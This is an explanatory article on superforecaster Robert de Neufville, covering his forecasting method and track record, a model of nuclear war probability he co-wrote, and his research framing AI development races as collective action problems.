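# Robert de Neufville on forecasting and global catastrophic risk, including AI

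## De Neufville's career and how he makes forecasts

Robert de Neufville is a forecaster and political writer who lives in Hawaii. He practises judgmental forecasting, which means putting probabilities on future events by reasoning from evidence instead of running a fixed statistical model. He is a "superforecaster", someone whose scored forecasts placed them in about the top 2% of a large tournament that the US government ran in the 2010s. For years he also worked on global catastrophic risk, the risk of events that severely harm human civilization worldwide, and wrote about nuclear war and artificial intelligence in particular. The two lines of work are somewhat hard to combine, because forecasters earn trust by answering many questions that resolve soon, and almost no questions about catastrophes do.

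### Career

De Neufville earned a degree in government from Harvard in 1992 and a master's in political science from Berkeley in 1996, according to the biography that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) posted when he joined. The details that follow come from *Robert de Neufville, Writer and Superforecaster*, an interview for The 92 Report, a podcast about his Harvard class. He worked as a management consultant for a couple of years, then spent more than a decade in graduate school studying political theory. He taught at Berkeley and San Francisco State. Around the time of the 2008 financial crisis, he left without finishing his doctorate, and then worked as a freelance editor and political blogger.

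While he was supposed to be writing his dissertation, he was winning contests on an early fantasy-sports site where people predicted athletes' statistics. He said in *How to Predict the Future with Accuracy*, a January 2025 episode of the podcast Policy Prompt, that he thinks he was one of the few people on the site who systematically projected from past performance.

De Neufville started at GCRI as an associate who wrote the institute's news summary. An August newsletter, posted on the same page as GCRI's *NonProphets Podcast*, announced his promotion to Director of Communications, in charge of the website, the newsletter and media outreach. GCRI's *November Newsletter* page still gives him that title in its notice of a 2021 paper on AI and collective action. By 25 April 2022, The Metaculus Journal (2022), a podcast from the forecasting platform Metaculus, called him the former director,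 so he left the post between that notice and the podcast.

He then started a newsletter, *Telling the Future*, which covers forecasting, politics, economics, AI and existential risk. In an interview recorded on 27 April 2022, he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund had given him a grant to write it, and that he launched early because a war in Ukraine looked likely. He later said that it had about 1,500 subscribers, that nothing was behind a paywall, and that it was a long way from providing a living. Its archive runs to at least July 2026.

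He has also co-hosted the podcast NonProphets since about 2017 with two other superforecasters, listed in the episode notes as Atief and Scott. The show mixes politics, interviews and an annual attempt to predict the Pantone Color of the Year. He is paid to forecast for Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the tournament, and for the Swift Centre, which sells forecasts to decision-makers. He has also worked with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.

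### The tournament and the Brier score

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, set up the tournament to find out whether anyone could forecast geopolitical events much better than chance. There was doubt because the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that experts were poor at it. Experts who forced every question into a single ideology, whom he called hedgehogs, did worse than the "foxes" who mixed approaches.

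Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team, the Good Judgment Project, and won. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that they recruited thousands of online volunteers to answer IARPA's questions, named the top 2% each year superforecasters, and put them on teams the following year so that they could collaborate on special forums. De Neufville heard about the project on the radio, joined in what he remembers as its third year, and qualified after one season; the Policy Prompt hosts date this to 2014. Good Judgment has since promoted strong performers from its public site, Good Judgment Open, though de Neufville says he doesn't know exactly what standard it applies.

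The top 2% of forecasters in one year will include some who were lucky as well as some who were skilled, so the following years are the real test of skill. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Superforecasting with Robert de Neufville* (2020), de Neufville, a participant who is openly proud of the results, says that the group stayed ahead. He says its forecasts 300 days before a question resolved were more accurate than other people's at 100 days, and that it beat intelligence analysts who had classified information.

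The tournament could rank people because it scored them with a formula borrowed from weather forecasting, the Brier score. For a single question it is

B = (f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + …

with one term for each possible outcome. Here f is the probability the forecaster gave to that outcome, and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Take a yes-or-no question and a forecast of 70% for yes, which implies 30% for no. If the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2, and a coin-flip 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens.

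Under this formula, where lower scores are better, forecasters can expect to do best by giving their honest estimates. If the true chance of yes is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is 2(f − p)² + 2p(1 − p). The first term is zero only when f equals p. So on a question with a true chance of 70%, someone who says 70% can expect 0.42, while someone who exaggerates to 90% can expect 0.50, no better than the coin-flipper. The second term depends only on the question, so skill can't reduce it. This is why de Neufville won't say how accurate he is in absolute terms. He compares being asked that to being asked how good professional basketball players are at jump shots without being told where they shoot from. He thinks the useful comparison is with other forecasters on the same questions.

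Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, can only be judged over many forecasts. De Neufville's own example is his worst miss. The night before the 2016 US election, he gave Hillary Clinton a 97% chance of winning, which scores 1.88 by the formula. He called it a bad forecast in hindsight, but pointed out that he had said 97% more than thirty times and that this was the only failure. A well-calibrated forecaster would miss about one in 33 forecasts made at 97%, so his record is consistent with good calibration, but it is weak evidence for it. A forecaster whose "97%" events happened only 90% of the time would still miss at most one of 33 independent questions about one time in seven.

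### How he builds a forecast

A forecast starts with a question, which needs a deadline, a clear rule for deciding the answer, and someone who cares about the result. De Neufville thinks writing such questions is a separate skill, because the most precise ones are often the least useful. In the Policy Prompt interview, he describes a government that wants to know whether a mask mandate would save lives, and so asks forecasters how many people will die with a mandate and how many without. Good forecasters will predict more deaths with a mandate because they know that governments impose mandates when a pandemic is already bad. Asking what would happen if the government imposed a mandate today, all else equal, gets closer to the policy question, but nobody can score the answer.

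He then looks for the base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. If something has happened seven times in 50 years, he starts from a 14% chance that it happens in the coming year. For an election, he looks at how incumbents have done in comparable elections with a comparable economy. The hard part is deciding which past cases count as similar. When he can't tell which comparison fits, he tries several and triangulates. He keeps his models simple, often no more than a spreadsheet, because elaborate ones tend to fit the quirks of past data and give falsely precise answers. He can use this approach even on subjects he knows nothing about. When Good Judgment asked about death rates by age group in English districts, for example, he mostly projected the existing trends.

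He adjusts for the case at hand only after this. For a football player's catches, he might consider an injury or a strong opposing defence. He also reads specialists at this stage. He says that superforecasters "bash on" subject experts for giving poor probabilities, but he depends on those experts completely for facts. His rule of thumb for extreme probabilities is that someone at 98% has left only 2% for everything they failed to think of, which is very little on a complicated question.

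De Neufville admits that he updates his forecasts badly. He told 80,000 Hours that a first pass may get a forecaster 80% of the way with little effort, but that he has lost points by failing to keep up with later news. He blames this partly on a lack of money. Much of the field relies on volunteers with full-time jobs, so even group forecasts can be slow to change.

De Neufville settles on his own number before he looks at anyone else's, so that he doesn't anchor on a confident colleague. As a last step, he reads the others' reasons and revises. Good Judgment combines the individual forecasts into something close to a median and then "extremizes" it, pushing the result away from 50%, because averaging pulls the result towards the middle. If ten people each say 70% based on different pieces of evidence, the combined evidence may justify more than 70%.

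After a question resolves, he asks what probability he should have given, based on the information available when he made the forecast. He keeps his log on Fatebook, a website for recording predictions. De Neufville acknowledges that it is unclear how much of this another person could copy. Good Judgment sells training in "superforecasting", its trademark, but he says he isn't sure what the word means as a technique, since researchers worked backwards from what good forecasters happened to do. He compares it to shooting free throws, where a coach can explain the form but most people will still miss. His newsletter posts on forecasting practice include *The Outside View* (August 2023), *Is Forecasting Just Vibes?* (August 2024) and *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (February 2025).

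### The track record

No complete public score exists for de Neufville's forecasts. The tournament's organisers kept his scores while it ran. In 2020 he said he could state his Brier score for the previous year, but he did not give it. He told Policy Prompt that nobody except him keeps score of his newsletter forecasts. The nearest substitute is the Fatebook log that he says he links from the newsletter, though such a log covers only the forecasts its owner enters.

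What remains is a handful of dated forecasts. The scores below apply the formula above to the numbers he gave.

| Question | His forecast | When | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Britain vote to leave the EU? | 30% | Before the June 2016 vote | Leave won | 0.98 |
| Will Clinton win the US presidency? | 97% | Night before the November 2016 election | Trump won | 1.88 |
| Will new US COVID-19 cases fall from about 25,000 a day to about 2,000 within six days? | "Basically" 0% | April 2020 | They did not | About 0 |
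| Will Russia invade Ukraine? | "Probably not", no number | January 2022 | Russia invaded on 24 February | None |
| How will the war in Ukraine end? | Military stalemate 64%, negotiated stalemate 25%, Russian defeat 6%, escalation 5% | 3 June 2022 | No settlement by May 2026 | 0.20 if military stalemate is the answer |
| Will Harris win the US presidency? | Above 50% | Before the November 2024 election | Trump won | Above 0.5 |

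This list looks very bad, but it isn't a representative sample of his forecasts. Most of the entries are mistakes de Neufville described when an interviewer asked about them. People rarely talk about the hundreds of dull questions that determine a tournament ranking.

The misses share a mistake that intelligence analysts call mirror imaging, which is assuming that the other side sees the world as you do. De Neufville says he found it hard to imagine why people would vote for Trump in 2024, and that this probably biased his election forecast. He thinks the prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat him for good reasons. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, he reasoned that an attack made no strategic sense for Russia, so it probably wouldn't happen.

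He changed his mind in February, when Russia began moving blood supplies and altering its conscription rules. Clay Graubard, a forecaster who shared the 80,000 Hours interview with him, had put the chance of an invasion at 62% around 1 January and at 88% at the start of February, which earns a Brier score of 0.03. Graubard had a theory of what Russia wanted and what losses it would accept to get it, and at the peak he worked eight or nine hours a day. De Neufville conceded that Graubard had been much more right than he was, though he still thought the final forecasts of 96% to 99% left too little room for surprises.

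COVID-19 showed the strengths of de Neufville's method and later its limits. In April 2020 he looked at a published survey of infectious-disease experts, some of whom, by his recollection, gave a 5% or 10% chance that positive tests would collapse within a week. He thought this was virtually impossible. Other forecasts in the survey fell far short of the actual growth in cases and deaths. He thought the experts knew the virus but had not thought much about what 5% means, while good forecasters simply fitted an exponential curve and read off next week's value.

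He gave the Future of Life Institute longer-term opinions without numbers. He thought there was a good chance that social distancing would continue well into 2021, and it did. He also found a vaccine in the near future really hard to imagine, but British and American regulators authorised the first one that December, a little over seven months later. By 2022 he was saying that new variants had repeatedly proved him overconfident. Looking up how variants behaved in other diseases had not helped. Fitting a curve to last week's cases is very useful for forecasting next week's, but it can't predict the effects of a variant that does not exist yet.

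De Neufville expected Ukraine to hold out against Russia longer than many people did, but he did not think Kyiv would hold indefinitely, and he had mostly accepted the expert consensus that Russia would perform better than it did. *War of Attrition* (de Neufville, 2022) contains his most explicit forecast, the four probabilities in the table. He thought the most likely outcome was a military stalemate in which the armies would eventually settle into a stable line, Russia would keep substantial territory in the south and east, and a formal peace could be years away.

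That has held up fairly well. Ukraine did break through in the Kharkiv region and retake the city of Kherson in autumn 2022, but neither side has won since. *Russia's War in Ukraine*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that efforts to negotiate a ceasefire have repeatedly failed and that Russia still believes it is winning a war of attrition. *Ukraine Endgame*, published by JPMorganChase in May 2026, predicts that negotiations rather than fighting will decide the war.

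The forecast is hard to score properly because it breaks his own first rule. It has no deadline, and it doesn't define when a stalemate counts as military and when as negotiated. If the present deadlock is taken as the outcome, the forecast scores 0.20, compared with 0.75 for someone who gave each of the four outcomes 25%. If the two governments sign an armistice along the front line next year and a judge counts that as "negotiated", the same forecast scores 0.98. His estimates of nuclear use in the same war are even harder to score.

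His status as a superforecaster shows that he beat nearly everyone else in the pool over many questions, most of them political or economic. That is a good reason to prefer his forecast to a pundit's when nothing else is known, but it can't settle any one of these cases or show that a particular 70% should have been 60%. De Neufville says that from a single case "you basically can infer almost nothing". If someone gives 1% to an event that then happens, he says, there is some reason to doubt them, but it may have been the one time in a hundred. He said in 2020 that testing had shown superforecasters outperform others up to perhaps two years ahead, but nobody had checked whether they can forecast usefully ten years ahead.

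## Estimating the chance of nuclear war and other rare catastrophes

De Neufville normally starts a forecast from a base rate, but nuclear war barely has one. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018), written at GCRI, Seth Baum, de Neufville and Anthony Barrett tried to address this problem by breaking the risk into steps, some of which have happened often enough to count. Baum, GCRI's director, and Barrett had already modelled accidental war between the United States and Russia.

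They define nuclear war as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons. By that definition there had been one, World War II, in the 72 years since the weapons appeared. That suggests a rate of 1 in 72, or about 1.4% a year, which the authors think is a bad estimate for four reasons:

- World War II can't happen again in the same way. The United States invented the bomb partway through the war and had no nuclear retaliation to fear.
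- The risk depends on current politics, so a 72-year average is a poor guide to a year with a crisis in it.
- Several incidents may have come close to nuclear war. If one or two had gone differently, the count would be higher.
- Anyone counting past nuclear wars lives in a world that no huge one has destroyed. Survivors would see a history without one even if the risk had been high all along.

The last two suggest that the true rate is above 1 in 72, but they don't say by how much.

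### The 14 scenarios

The model has two main branches. In one, a government knows that it is not under nuclear attack and chooses to strike first, as the United States did in 1945. In the other, a government wrongly believes that it is under nuclear attack and retaliates. Specialists call this inadvertent nuclear war, and it can happen even if deterrence works perfectly and nobody wants to strike first.

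The total yearly rate is

λ = (λ_T × P_T) + (λ_F × P_F)

Here λ_T is how often threats arise that could provoke a deliberate first strike, and P_T is the chance that such a threat leads to one. λ_F is how often a government falsely believes it is under nuclear attack, and P_F is the chance that it then launches.

Baum and colleagues split these branches into 14 scenarios and sorted 60 historical incidents among them. Adding up their list gives these totals:

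| How the war starts | Scenarios | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate first strike after a war or crisis that leaders chose to escalate | 3 | 29 |
| Deliberate first strike after a war or crisis that escalated against leaders' wishes | 3 | 5 |
| Mistaken retaliation after a nuclear explosion that was not an act of war, such as an accident or terrorism | 4 | 11 |
| Mistaken retaliation after a false alarm | 4 | 15 |

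The word "inadvertent" can be confusing here because the paper also uses it for the escalation in the table's second row. In the paper's example, NATO hunts submarines in the Barents Sea during a conventional war and unintentionally threatens Soviet nuclear forces, so Moscow feels pressure to use those forces before it loses them. Neither side wanted the escalation, but the final decision to launch would still be deliberate.

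The 60 incidents include World War II itself, so 59 are events that might have led to nuclear war and did not. They range from the Cuban missile crisis to the Islamic State's attempt to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. The paper lists no incidents for two scenarios, unwanted escalation from a proxy war and an accidental detonation on foreign soil. The second gap is doubtful, because the paper classifies the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed American bomber at Thule, Greenland, under "home soil", although Greenland belongs to Denmark.

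The authors warn against treating these counts as frequencies. They searched some categories more thoroughly than others, and they expect that they found a larger share of American incidents than of others because the United States is relatively open about them.

### One false alarm, step by step

In the 2018 paper's model, for example, one path to war begins with a false alarm caused by human error. The paper gives this scenario few steps but suggests adding detail from Barrett and Baum's earlier work, which followed an alarm up the American chain of command. An alarm automatically sets off a Missile Display Conference. If the officers can't dismiss it, they call a Threat Assessment Conference, and if they still can't, a Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president. The yearly rate of war from this cause is the rate of alarms multiplied by three conditional probabilities: that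 the alarm reaches the second conference, that it goes on to the third, and that the president then launches.

On 9 November 1979, a technician at NORAD, the North American air defence command, mistakenly loaded a training tape into a live computer. The screens showed a major Soviet attack. Missile crews went on high alert and bombers prepared to take off. The alarm escalated to a threat assessment conference, which officers ended after six minutes because radar and satellites showed no missiles.

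In the model, this counts as one alarm that passed the first step and stopped at the second. A few dozen such cases would give a usable estimate for both steps, but they would provide no evidence about whether a president who was told that missiles were coming would launch.

Other false alarms ended at different stages. In 1983 a Soviet satellite mistook sunlight on clouds for an American missile, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not report it to his superiors. In 1995 Russian radar picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket. Norway had announced the launch, but nobody had told the radar technicians. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the suitcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. This is a single case, and it probably came as close to the last step as any false alarm in the list.

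### Why the paper gives no overall probability

Baum and colleagues do not estimate the total probability of nuclear war. They say an estimate would take "considerable guesswork" and would probably be quite wrong. They would need to know how close each incident came to nuclear war, and historians disagree about that. Some think many of the incidents came very close, while at least one scholar thinks none has since 1945. De Neufville told 80,000 Hours that he had worked on the close calls in particular and that, although some were harrowing, he ended up thinking many had not been all that close.

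The estimated risk of nuclear war depends heavily on the chance that a false alarm leads to war. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 0.8 serious false alarms a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to war. The rate of war, λ, is then 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008, or 0.08% a year. The chance of at least one war in t years is 1 − e^(−λt), so over a century it is 1 − e^(−0.08), or about 7.7%. If each alarm instead has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to war, the yearly risk rises to 0.8% and the risk over a century to about 55%.

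We can't tell from history which of these is right. In 72 years there would have been about 58 alarms. The chance of getting through all of them without a war is 94% if each carries a 1 in 1,000 risk and 56% if each carries a 1 in 100 risk, so a peaceful record is unsurprising either way. The record is strong evidence against a 1 in 10 risk, which would give a less than 1% chance of getting this far, though the point about survivors weakens even that inference.

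The authors draw one qualitative conclusion. They point out that 11 of their 14 scenarios involve some kind of mistake, which raises doubts about how far we can rely on deterrence. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the number of scenarios depends on how finely the authors divided each branch, and the three scenarios without a mistake contain nearly half of the incidents.

### Guessed probabilities and linked incidents

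The obvious complaint about such a model is that it replaces one big guess with several small ones. The paper gives a good example in Martin Hellman's 2008 estimate of the risk that a crisis like the one over Cuba would lead to war between Russia and the United States. Hellman used history to estimate that there are 0.06 triggering events a year and that each has a one in three chance of becoming a full crisis. He had no data on the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, or the chance that this leads to full-scale war, so he used a range of 10% to 50% for each. Multiplying the four numbers gives a risk of 0.02% to 0.5% a year, a 25-fold spread that comes entirely from the two guesses.

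Baum and colleagues would make the spread even wider. They note that Hellman's historical figures rest on only three possible triggering events, so those should have been ranges too. They defend the method because ranges show which guesses matter most and therefore deserve more research. They also think a list of steps is useful before anyone puts numbers on it, because each step is a place to intervene. For example, governments can reduce false alarms from military exercises by not holding provocative ones when tensions are high, while false alarms from weather rockets require better monitoring instead.

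Another problem is that incidents cluster. The Cuban missile crisis and its immediate aftermath account for six of the 60 entries, including one in which a bear at an air defence site in Minnesota indirectly set off a launch alarm in Wisconsin. De Neufville and his co-authors accept that it would be a mistake to treat these six as independent events. They say that high tensions raise all four numbers in their equation at once, because crises produce more threats and more false alarms, and leaders are readier to act on both. But the 2018 model has no term for tension, and they list adding one as future work.

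The omission can matter a lot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one false alarm in ten happens during a crisis and has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to war, while the rest each have a 1 in 10,000 chance. At 0.8 alarms a year, the total risk is about 0.087% a year, almost the same as in the first example, but 92% of it comes from the crisis alarms. The average would greatly overstate the danger in a quiet year and understate it in a year like 1962.

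### Forecasting nuclear use in Ukraine

In March 2022, de Neufville forecast a 4% chance of at least one death from nuclear use by 1 July 2022, according to Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, an October 2022 commentary critical of such estimates. He explained in April that he meant use in war, not a test. He had mostly been thinking of Russia setting off a small "tactical" weapon inside Ukraine to change the course of the fighting.

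He put the risk in normal times at about 0.4% a year, or 1 in 250. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* lists the same figure in a table of published estimates, as Good Judgment's 2018 forecast for a state detonating a nuclear weapon and killing at least one person. An annual risk of 0.4% is about 0.13% over four months, so his wartime forecast was about thirty times his peacetime one.

De Neufville told 80,000 Hours that he had no principled explanation for putting the nuclear risk at 1 in 25 and that the number "felt right to me". He had looked for comparable wars but didn't find good ones. Norms against nuclear use were weaker during the Korean War, and Russia was winning in Syria anyway. An excellent forecaster he knew thought the risk might be 20%, which seemed far too high to him, and 1% seemed too low.

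By the 27 April interview, he thought 4% had been too high and suggested "maybe 1% or something" for tactical use, without specifying a time period. He had learned that a Russian launch order has to pass through more procedures than he had assumed, and Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline. Escalation was also slower than he had feared. Clay Graubard, the other guest, said 12.5%, but for a war he thought could easily last a year or more. Because of the difference in time periods, the two estimates can't be compared directly.

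On 16 October, as Russian threats revived the question of nuclear war, de Neufville (2022) published *The Nuclear Option*, subtitled "Will Putin choose escalation?", in the *International Politics* section of his newsletter. That month Samotsvety (2022), a team of forecasters, gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon of any type in Ukraine within a year, which it did not do.

### Why scores say so little about rare events

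Nobody used a nuclear weapon by 1 July 2022, so de Neufville's 4% forecast gets a Brier score of 2 × 0.04² = 0.0032. A forecast of 1% would have scored 0.0002, and 20% would have scored 0.08. All of these are much better than the 0.5 for a 50% forecast, and a forecast of 0% would have received a perfect score of 0.

The score separates forecasts less as the probabilities get smaller. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000002 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0002. The second forecaster thinks the danger is ten times greater, which could justify a very different defence policy, but the difference between their scores would be lost to rounding in any normal forecasting record. Even if the event happens, they score about 1.996 and 1.960. A logarithmic score would then penalize the 0.1% forecaster much more heavily, but it would not help much in years when nothing happens.

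The solution is to ask many questions. If a forecaster gave each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and none happened, there would be good reason to think the forecaster was too pessimistic. The chance of none happening would be only about 5% if the true risk of each were 1%, compared with 74% if it were 0.1%. Forecasts of nuclear war can't be tested this way because nobody can run 300 independent trials of it.

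De Neufville told the Future of Life Institute in 2020 that the platform he used accepted only whole percentages, so he rounded anything below half a percent down to zero. His own peacetime estimate for nuclear use would have been recorded as zero. Small numbers also get misstated in conversation. Graubard recalled that Samotsvety had put the chance of a nuclear strike on London early in the war at 0.8% or 0.9%, but Samotsvety give their March figure as about 0.01% for the following month.

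In 2020, de Neufville was asked how narrow the error range on a 2% forecast of global catastrophe could be. He said this was really hard to know, because calculating an error range requires many similar cases and, with luck, there will never be many. He suggested estimating the steps to a catastrophe separately, as the nuclear model does. A forecaster might judge some steps better than the whole, and each real event, such as a pandemic, adds a little to the base rate.

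### Whether the numbers are worth having

Critics think forecasters should stop giving these numbers. According to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, an estimate of likelihood is valid only if there are enough cases to form a probability distribution. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, made a similar argument in 2022. Baum replied that a lack of cases rules out only frequentist methods, which infer a probability from how often something has happened. A Bayesian starts with a subjective probability and revises it as evidence comes in, which is possible even for an event that has never occurred.

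Brookings accepts that as a way for people to organize their own beliefs, but not as a way to learn how likely Putin is to use a nuclear weapon. Well-informed people disagree wildly, and nobody can tell who is right. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy put them at 1 in 100. The commentary also argues that estimates tend to rise more easily than they fall, because governments make threats in public and often restrain themselves in private. This is its best point, and de Neufville's 4% is consistent with it, since he lowered his estimate after learning more about the controls on Russian weapons and the contacts between the two militaries.

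Brookings suggests studying the paths to nuclear use and how to block them, and saying "more than yesterday" instead of giving a percentage. The 2018 paper does something very close to the first of these. Saying "more than yesterday" doesn't work well when a policy lowers one risk and raises another. Keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice may deter an attack, but it also makes a mistaken launch more likely. Baum and colleagues point out that the best alert level depends on the relative size of those two probabilities, so anyone who sets that level is making a judgement about them, even without stating it.

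Some institutions have continued to work on nuclear forecasting. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) argues that forecasting can help governments manage escalation. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues surveyed experts on the chance that nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045. De Neufville's question set the threshold at a single death, and published estimates often differ in how they define the event. The estimates that 80,000 Hours collected range from 0.4% to 2.2% a year, which compounds to between 26% and 82% by 2100, but part of that range reflects different definitions rather than disagreement about the risk.

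The main use for such numbers is calculating expected value, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people (another invented figure), a risk of 0.08% a year means 800,000 expected deaths a year, and 0.8% means 8 million, so a tenfold error in the probability produces a tenfold error in the expected deaths. De Neufville told the Future of Life Institute that he favours these calculations but regards them as rough, because the value of an outcome depends on practically endless consequences and nobody can forecast them all. He also doubted that governments would act on them, because leaders like to plan for one expected future and a politician who spends money preventing a disaster has no visible result to point to.

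While at GCRI, de Neufville held that a superforecaster's estimate is one piece of data for a research paper and can't replace the argument. People on a forecasting platform have reason to trust his number because of his past scores, but an academic paper has to persuade readers by its reasoning. The academic standard seems right for catastrophes, since his past scores come from other kinds of questions over much shorter periods.

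He also wanted forecasters and subject experts to work on such problems together. He suggested something like the Delphi method, in which each member of a group makes an estimate alone and then revises it, as he did in his own forecasting. In April 2020, he said he would love to do this with an epidemiologist.

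## AI as a collective action problem, and lessons from other global risks

De Neufville studied how likely a nuclear catastrophe is, and in his AI research at GCRI he examined why people who would all prefer a safe outcome might fail to get one. In *Collective action on artificial intelligence* (2021), he and Baum reviewed the research on this problem and explained the social science behind it, which they thought most work on AI had neglected.

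They define collective action broadly, as any situation in which it takes two or more agents to achieve a goal. It becomes a collective action problem when individuals acting in their own interest produce a result that is worse for the group.

### Types of collective action

De Neufville and Baum mainly distinguish collective action problems by whether individual and collective interests conflict. When these interests mostly agree, people only have to coordinate, and the problem is generally easier to solve. Their example is creating common platforms for AI, where developers may disagree about which platform to use but all gain from sharing one. Their example of conflicting interests is adversarial AI competition, where one developer can gain at everyone else's expense.

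The type of good also matters. A good is excludable if its owner can keep people from using it, and rivalrous if using it leaves less for others. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, de Neufville (2021) writes that interests are typically easiest to align when a good is excludable but not rivalrous, because only those who pay can use it and the supply doesn't run out. The AI examples below are illustrations and not the paper's own:

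| | Rivalrous | Not rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | An AI chip | Paid access to a chatbot (nearly) |
| **Not excludable** | Volunteers' time for checking AI-written bug reports | A published method for making models safer |

The published method is one of what economists call public goods, which companies tend to undersupply. Suppose it costs 10 to develop and is worth 4 to each of five companies. Together they would gain a net 10, but a company that paid for it alone would lose 6, so each waits for another to pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) considers AI safety as a whole in these terms.

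De Neufville and Baum also ask whether the result depends on a single actor or on some combination of actors. The usual distinction is whether the result depends on the total effort, the best single effort or the weakest one. Suppose three AI companies put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into safety. If they are collecting reports of AI accidents, every report helps, so the total of 16 matters. If they are looking for a safety method that anyone can copy, the best effort, 9, may be enough. If all three hold equally dangerous models and want to keep them from thieves, the weakest effort, 2, decides the result. A thief needs to rob only one company, so more effort by the most careful one would achieve nothing.

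### A race between two developers

AI races are a major focus of the literature that de Neufville and Baum reviewed. They don't think a race is necessarily dangerous, since it could bring useful AI sooner. It becomes dangerous when a developer's interest in speed conflicts with everyone's interest in safety.

A small example with invented payoffs shows how this happens. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

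| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B is careful, developer A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and so does B whatever A does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both rush and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each by being careful. Promising to be careful does not help, because each developer would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

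If the payoff for mutual care rises from 3 to 5, A does best to be careful when B is careful, earning 5 instead of 4. A still does better to rush if B rushes. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt, and A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will be careful with probability q, A can expect 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q from being careful and 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q from rushing, so care is better when q is above one half. An inspection that raises A's confidence that B will be careful from 40% to 60% is therefore enough to change A's decision, without any penalty. In the original game, A could expect 1 + 2q from being careful and 2 + 2q from rushing, so rushing was better however confident A was in B.

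De Neufville and Baum's paper reviews existing work and has no new data, so it can't show which of these games real developers are playing. It does show that people who assume every AI problem is a prisoner's dilemma may choose the wrong remedy. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, also uses several games. It treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and standard-setting as coordination. These are reasonable guesses, but nobody measured the incentives in actual companies.

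Some later models start from payoffs even less favourable to safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe developers each get 2 in a round, while two safe ones each get 1. The prisoner's dilemma arises only because risk builds up over the race, since in a single round, leaving aside any disaster, both developers do better if both are unsafe. Over a whole race, two developers who always play safe can expect 59 each, and two who never do can expect 68 × (1 − p) each, where p is the chance that accumulated risk wipes out a developer's winnings. Both therefore do worse by always being unsafe than by always being safe once p exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13%.

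Root (2026), of the research organisation RAND, similarly found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. These arguments depend on governments and companies believing that the risk is high. In the 2026 experiment's model, a developer who thinks p is 2% expects a payoff of about 67 from mutual recklessness and 59 from mutual care. The disagreement is then about the size of the risk, which a payoff table can't settle.

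*Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the prisoner's dilemma more directly. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do about as wide a range of intellectual work as people can. The paper presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest, partly because the prize may be smaller than advocates think and partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

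That last effect can make talk of a race self-fulfilling. In the assurance game above, an American government that thinks China is less than 50% likely to show restraint should rush, even if China would have been careful. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the technology industry used the story of a race with China to seek military partnerships and lighter regulation, among other things, and argues that the story may rest on basic misconceptions. The article draws mainly on a forthcoming paper by its author and colleagues, so it presents one side of an ongoing dispute. But it identifies a real danger in describing AI as a race before checking whether China is racing.

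De Neufville and Baum distinguish near-term races, such as corporate competition and the development of military AI, from long-term races to build AGI or superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They point out that near-term races could affect long-term ones. For example, rival militaries that get used to hiding their AI programs might find it harder to verify a later agreement on superintelligence. The two kinds of race have become harder to separate since 2021, because the leading companies now use the same staff and computers to sell current models and pursue AGI.

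### Regulation, markets and self-organizing

De Neufville and Baum discuss three kinds of solution to collective action problems: government regulation, private markets and community self-organizing. They conclude that all three can help but none is likely to solve every problem, so they suggest a mix that works in different ways and at different scales. They add that the right mix depends on factors such as how open developers are about their technology.

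This is sensible but very general. The race example gives a better idea of where each solution is strong or weak.

A government can change the payoffs by fining developers that rush. With a fine of 2 points, rushing is worth 2 against a careful rival and 0 against another rusher, while care is still worth 3 and 1. Both developers will then be careful even if they don't trust each other. But the regulator has to be able to tell who is rushing, which is one reason openness matters. It also needs authority over both developers, which no government has in a race between the United States and China.

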